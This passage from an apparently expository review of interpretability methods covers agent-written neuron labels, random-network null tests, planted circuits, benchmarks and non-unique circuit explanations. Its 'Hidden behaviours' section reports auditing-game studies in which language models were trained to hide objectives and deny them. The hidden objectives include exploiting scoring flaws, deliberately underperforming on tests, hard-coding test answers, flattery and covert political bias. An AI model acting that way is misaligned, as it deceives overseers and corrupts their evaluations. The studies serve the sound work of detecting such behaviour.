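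To measure MAIA's accuracy, Rott Shaham and colleagues built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. For real neurons, they compared descriptions by how well each predicted which new images would activate the neuron. MAIA did better than an earlier automatic labelling method and often did about as well as human experts. But it sometimes searched mainly for evidence that agreed with its first guess, and it still needed human supervision.

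Agents cost much more than one-shot labels because they reread the record of their earlier steps at every new step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and an agent takes 20 steps. It reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000. At $1 per million tokens, that is 21 cents per neuron, or about $28,000 for 131,072 neurons, compared with $110 for the cheapest labels. Reusing earlier computation can lower the cost, while images and longer experiments raise it. An analyst would probably reserve agents for the directions or neurons that matter most.

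#### The neuron audits of 2026

Agents also did much of the work behind the claim that most neurons are readable. Cammarata's essay advocates experiments at "agentic scale" on a network's own neurons, and he used AI tools to judge the random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Without them, at five minutes per neuron, the sample would have taken him about 42 hours. Hindustan Times notes that it is too early to tell whether the approach will scale to the millions of neurons in the most capable models. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and leaves the details to a companion paper.

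The essay also shows how an automatic tool can mislead. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions because it activated on text that had nothing to do with the ship. In many of these cases the next word was "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it analyzed only the words before each activation. Cammarata says that when his team examined supposedly unrelated functions in depth, they almost always found a similar cause. This error made the neuron look less readable than it was. A tool that finds common themes too readily would have the opposite effect, and a researcher who hopes to find order has less reason to look for that error.

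The companion paper appeared on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Agents write the descriptions, and the paper evaluates them with four kinds of test:

- detection, or telling which texts activate the neuron,
- mode classification, which concerns the separate patterns a neuron may respond to,
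- simulation, or predicting the activations themselves, and
- input synthesis, or writing new text that should activate the neuron.

Input synthesis is the hardest test to pass with a vague description. "Something about places" might fit every text in a collection, but it would be little help in writing a sentence that activates a neuron for Colorado. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado, with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A test on a few examples could easily miss the second mode, which is one reason to test a description in several ways.

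The paper also includes baselines with random directions, the kind of comparison that readers need to interpret the essay's 90 per cent.

### Flaws in how agents are scored

The usual way to score an agent is to give it a task that people have already solved and compare its answers with theirs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this on six circuits from the literature, with a system that explains the roles of components in a circuit. The system's explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts, but a closer look revealed several reasons to distrust the comparison.

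The experts' answers can be subjective or incomplete. Wang and colleagues called their choice of backup heads arbitrary, so an agent that chose a different cut-off would lose marks without having made a mistake. Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. An agent that doesn't remember the published circuit can still do well by guessing from general knowledge. Anyone who has read a few papers on attention heads could guess that a task with repeated names involves induction heads, and would often be right.

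The paper proposes testing whether components can replace each other, which doesn't require an answer from an expert. If an agent says that two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. An agent can't pass by remembering a paper's claims unless they are also true of the model. Two heads could be interchangeable even if the agent has misnamed the job they share, so the test is better at checking how an agent groups components than how it describes them.

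*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks an agent's research by rerunning the code behind its report and comparing the results with the claims. Many reruns failed for mundane reasons, such as missing software packages or activations with the wrong dimensions for the code that received them.

Some reports had problems that someone reading only the text would have missed. On a task about how a model predicts acronyms, an agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. All three reruns found overlapping circuits but gave a correlation of 0.72. A rerun is meant to reproduce the original number, so the higher score is no better. On the names task, an agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" its account, although the circuit's performance was −4.2 per cent. If that figure is a percentage of the model's logit difference, as is usual,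 the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name.

Someone could find the second mistake without a rerun by comparing the conclusion with the number. MechEvalAgent's comments tended to be more detailed and specific than those of human experts, which makes them useful for improving an agent. But detailed comments can still be wrong, and MechEvalAgent is itself an AI system, so someone has to check its judgements.

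### Choosing the question and judging the answer

Automation has advanced most on tasks with easily stated goals, such as finding the connections whose removal changes an output. Choosing which output to study is harder to automate. For instance, Lieberum and colleagues set aside how Chinchilla determines the right answer and studied only how it finds the letter that labels that answer. A search algorithm would have returned a circuit even for a badly chosen task.

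Experts also have to decide when an explanation is good enough, which depends on its intended use. "The Nth item in a list" may be adequate for predicting how Chinchilla handles ordinary exam questions, but it is inadequate for predicting what the model does with unusual labels. Speeding up the search doesn't determine which of these predictions an analyst should care about.

The same difficulty affects the neuron audits. Cammarata writes that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on how weak the activations examined are and on what counts as one thing. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but early reviewers felt unanchored when he removed it from a draft. When he counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons in the samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. Agents could apply any of these standards to millions of neurons,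 but the percentage would still depend on which one people had chosen.

Other researchers would choose very different standards. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the most capable models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be reasonable, because someone can know each neuron's main function without knowing how the neurons act together. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. To change his mind, someone would presumably have to choose one of those problems and then show that an audit's labels help with it.

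## How often the explanations are right

Nobody can check Cammarata's 90 per cent or Hilton's 0.01 per cent against a correct answer, because nobody has a full explanation of a large language model. Researchers can still test the methods that produce explanations by applying them to a network that has learned nothing, a network built to follow a known algorithm, or a model in which someone has hidden a behaviour for others to find.

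### Networks with nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most ways of interpreting neural networks have produced false findings like those in a 2009 brain-scanning study. In that study, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing 10,000 regions that contain only noise gives about 500 false findings.

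In an early example from machine learning, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's answer, by replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones. A map that shows what the classifier has learned should then change completely, but some maps still looked plausible. Those maps may mostly trace the outlines in the photograph, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

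Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with

- the same model before any training,
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size,
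- a copy with random weights except in the steps that turn tokens into numbers and back, and
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The researchers trained autoencoders on layers throughout each model and had a language model label 100 random directions from each autoencoder. To score a label, they showed the language model text with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the direction. The score is the chance that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

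In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings. The smallest models showed a clearer gap in label scores. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A random network can score well because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. One direction in an untrained network responded to "trainers". Another, in a network with random weights, responded to "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville. The automatic label for the "Stark" direction, which described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, had little to do with those examples.

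Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activate each direction. They used entropy, which is 0 if all of a direction's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if directions there represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it tended to stay low. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the autoencoders. A high average score could come from thousands of directions that each respond to a single word, and an analyst could get those words from the vocabulary without an autoencoder.

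In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they let each direction move a limited distance from its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values; these weights largely determine which texts activate each direction. Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

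| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts with few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions had more freedom than their name suggests. A direction with limited movement could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction (a cosine of 0.8), enough for a learned component with 0.6 of the direction's length. Even with fixed directions, the encoder could learn when to activate each one. But analysts usually read the directions as a list of what the layer contains. If an autoencoder scores almost as well when it can't choose them freely, the scores are poor evidence that the list is right.

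#### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a statistical test. The analyst applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so 20 are enough.

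The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks for each task. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers. Hewitt and Liang had found the same thing for ELMo using an untrained network.

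A third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The initial embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers on top of these embeddings, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. It was slightly higher with the trained layers, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance. Training had therefore added some knowledge of geography in those layers, but comparing them with guessing would have made the amount seem much larger.

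Besides using random weights as a null model, an analyst can shuffle the labels, reset a single block of the network, or randomly rotate the activations. Bau and colleagues used rotation when they tested whether single neurons matched concepts. Each comparison rules out a different mistake. Rotation, for instance, can show whether individual neurons match concepts better than random directions in the layer do, but not whether the layer learned anything.

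The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Analysts would state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, how much it changes with other data or random seeds, and which rival explanations fit equally well. The paper argues that many improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the size of probes, were themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the objection that better methods will remove the errors without the proposed approach. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce guesses rather than test them.

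### Networks with a planted answer

A method that does better on trained networks than on random ones has detected something learned, but its description may still be wrong. Checking the description requires a network whose algorithm is already known. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, makes such networks by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. These networks look little like trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero.

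Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic ones by training a new transformer to follow each program. Besides rewarding correct answers, they

1. chose a component of the new network for each step of the program,
2. swapped that component's activations between two inputs, and trained the network to change its answer as the program would, and
3. swapped the activations of the remaining components, and penalised any change in the answer.

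Without the last step, networks answered correctly but did part of the computation outside the planted circuit. The researchers used 16 of the 86 networks in the full collection to compare methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the planted circuit above the others.

ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, was among the best methods. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a filter to keep only the components a task needs. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages the gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

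By contrast, ordinary attribution patching had beaten ACDC on the less reliable hand-found circuits. But the planted circuits are flawed too, because Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because of how they trained them, and this would handicap attribution patching in particular. They suggest that a method that fails on these small networks will also fail on large language models, but that seems too strong if the failure comes from an unusual property of the small networks.

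Even when the correct circuit is known in advance, the result depends somewhat on the test. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only components in the planned circuit affected the model's output. When they replaced activations with zeros, other components also mattered. Those components could contribute a constant amount, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes, like the position information in Miller and colleagues' hand-built transformer.

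These networks can test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether it describes them well in words. To test descriptions, Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND, a collection of functions with known definitions. An automatic interpreter chooses inputs, receives the outputs and has to describe the function. The artificial neurons used to test MAIA served the same purpose for vision models.

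#### Planted directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders recover directions that are known to be there. They generated lists of 100 numbers, each by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four types of autoencoder to learn 3,200 directions each. They counted a planted direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

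When all the planted directions were equally common, three of the four types reconstructed about 67 per cent of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The directions they recovered were mainly the most common ones.

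The planted directions in this test interfere with each other more than they would in a layer of Llama, because two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with less than 0.02 in 4,096. Still, TopK's success in the simpler version shows that the problem could be solved. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable between random seeds on real activations, so the ranking from artificial data may not hold for language models.

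The results also show that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the true directions. An analyst working on a real layer would see that the dictionary accounts for 71 per cent of the variation, but could not tell that it misses more than nine-tenths of the true directions. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and they are also the ones an analyst is least likely to have thought of beforehand.

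#### A shared benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods mostly on ordinary language models, where the right answer is unknown. They used four tasks: the names task that Wang and colleagues had studied, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They could also check the methods directly on one further network, which had a planted circuit for the names task. Anyone can submit a method, and a hidden set of examples makes it harder to tune methods to the test.

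For circuits, they measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, so that they didn't have to choose one. They then calculated the average faithfulness over the range of sizes, and the average distance from 1, the score of a circuit that performs exactly like the model. If a method's circuits score 0.8 over half the range and 1.2 over the other half, their average faithfulness is 1.0, but their average distance is 0.2 because they never match the model. An analyst looking for components that help with the task would use the average faithfulness, while one who wants the model's whole algorithm, including parts that work against the right answer, would use the average distance.

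Half of the benchmark tested how well methods find circuits. Gradient-based methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. The other half tested whether a method could find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer, well enough that changing it there has the predicted effect. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for this purpose, did best. Directions from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons.

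The comparison gives distributed alignment search an advantage, because it learns from examples of the variable and sparse autoencoders do not. Distributed alignment search can also find a direction that the network doesn't normally use, as the dispute over the subspace illusion showed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later public competition on the same benchmark and reports large improvements from methods that can find variables encoded non-linearly. A null model is even more important for these methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which sufficiently flexible ones also found algorithms in random networks. For circuits, the most effective additions in the competition were combining several methods and leaving out components whose effects were unstable.

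### Hidden behaviours

Understanding a circuit in a small network is far from knowing what a large model might do. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it. In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found it. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

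Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and when a team succeeds, we can't tell which of its tools was responsible. People also can't replay the game, because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran the game many times with different tools.

Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing references or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if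 any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the auditor found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

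The three best tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role, which may reveal what it learned in training. None of them involves looking inside the model. Without a helper to write varied prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. They helped most on models that had learned it from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. On those models, chat alone succeeded 40.2 per cent of the time, and the five internal tools averaged 46.9 per cent. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Differences this small could change with a different set of 14 behaviours.

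Having the model complete raw text succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on the models trained on documents. These documents described the model's own flaw, and a model trained on them can be made to write more of them. The method was therefore recovering training data, which gives little reason to expect it to work on a model whose behaviour nobody had written down. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

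Internal tools can give an auditor real evidence of a behaviour, but prompting can supply it too. Some models, for example, were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turned to particular laws. In one group of models, an auditor using only chat found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor found it in 8, because the tool showed directions related to regulation and the auditor then asked about the subject. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

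In other cases the auditor had the evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed a direction for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger auditors to use the tools better, so the low figures for internal methods partly reflect Haiku's limits.

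The success rates may also be inflated. Someone who listed ten common chatbot faults without talking to the model would sometimes be right, and the table doesn't include that baseline. Ordinary conversation was enough to identify several behaviours, such as flattery. The comparison between tools is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

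All these exercises assume that there is one right answer to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, including

- (A or B) and not (A and B), and
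- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves.

They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The neuron computes "A or B" if anything above 0.2 counts as "on". It copies A if the cut-off is 0.45, and computes "A and B" if the cut-off is 0.7. Three such neurons have up to 27 combinations of readings, although some are inconsistent with what later neurons compute. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, about 45,500 in total.

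The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the candidates with interchange interventions and got a similar result, finding 159 locations with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Choosing the simplest one didn't solve this, because several could be equally simple.

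However, a fragment of a network can easily compute XOR by luck, because four possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer allow only 16 possible functions. A fragment of GPT-2 is much less likely to name the right person by luck in thousands of different sentences. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, although the number no longer clearly fell beyond four functions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that is also a yes-or-no task.

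*Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026) suggests that demanding tests can sometimes single out a location in a language model. It examines the names task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differ only in their random seed, looking for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the relevant information, up to a fixed threshold. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of the other five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. This establishes where the information is by this criterion, but not what steps the heads carry out. These five models also differed from GPT-2 small although all six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate, so an explanation of one model can't simply be applied to another that behaves the same way.

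#### How more interventions can help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small example to show why several explanations can pass the same test. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping only A always gives the right output, and so does keeping only B or keeping both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct explanation, that the network uses both, and leaves a tie between A and B.

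If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so that explanation is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves "both". As long as one of the candidates is exactly right, adding interventions can reduce the number of surviving explanations but never increase it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 only because they happened to remove all three name movers together.

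#### Whether one explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues also discuss how one might reply to their own result by arguing that several explanations can each be useful. Physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, even if it isn't the only one. Wu and colleagues had defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds.

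This reply is a good one for someone who wants to steer a model, since intervening at any of the 159 locations can change the XOR network's answer. It works less well for someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. Explanations that agree on every test can disagree on those inputs, and the tests provide no basis for preferring one of them. An analyst who wants to make such predictions should report all the explanations that passed, or at least say that others might pass.

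### Building interpretable networks instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use models they can understand from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. Her main argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it. If it were always right, one could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches a model's decisions 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one in ten, and the person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is wrong about theirs. Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests.

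That second claim doesn't extend easily to language. A language model's inputs are tokens, and no short list of rules predicts the next token nearly as well as a large transformer does. Concept bottleneck models predict from concepts that people name beforehand, so someone would have to name every concept needed to predict text.

*InterpBench* shows that training can give a transformer a known internal structure. Each of its networks took between one and eight hours to train on a single processor. But each network does only one simple task, and someone had to write the algorithm for that task first. Nobody can write an algorithm for answering arbitrary questions in English, which is why people train language models to do it.

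In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a less restrictive approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They let training determine the algorithm but forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the network that a given task didn't need. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, the remaining circuits were small enough for a person to follow from input to output, and many of their neurons matched recognisable concepts. This addresses a common difficulty in post-hoc work, where an analyst may be able to say what a neuron represents but can't follow its thousands of connections.

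For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but a sparse model still needed far more computation than an ordinary one of the same ability, partly because current processors are built for weights that are mostly not zero. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep the circuits readable in models anywhere near the size of the leading ones. They suggest training small sparse models to imitate parts of ordinary models, which would again raise the question of whether the imitation works the same way as the original.
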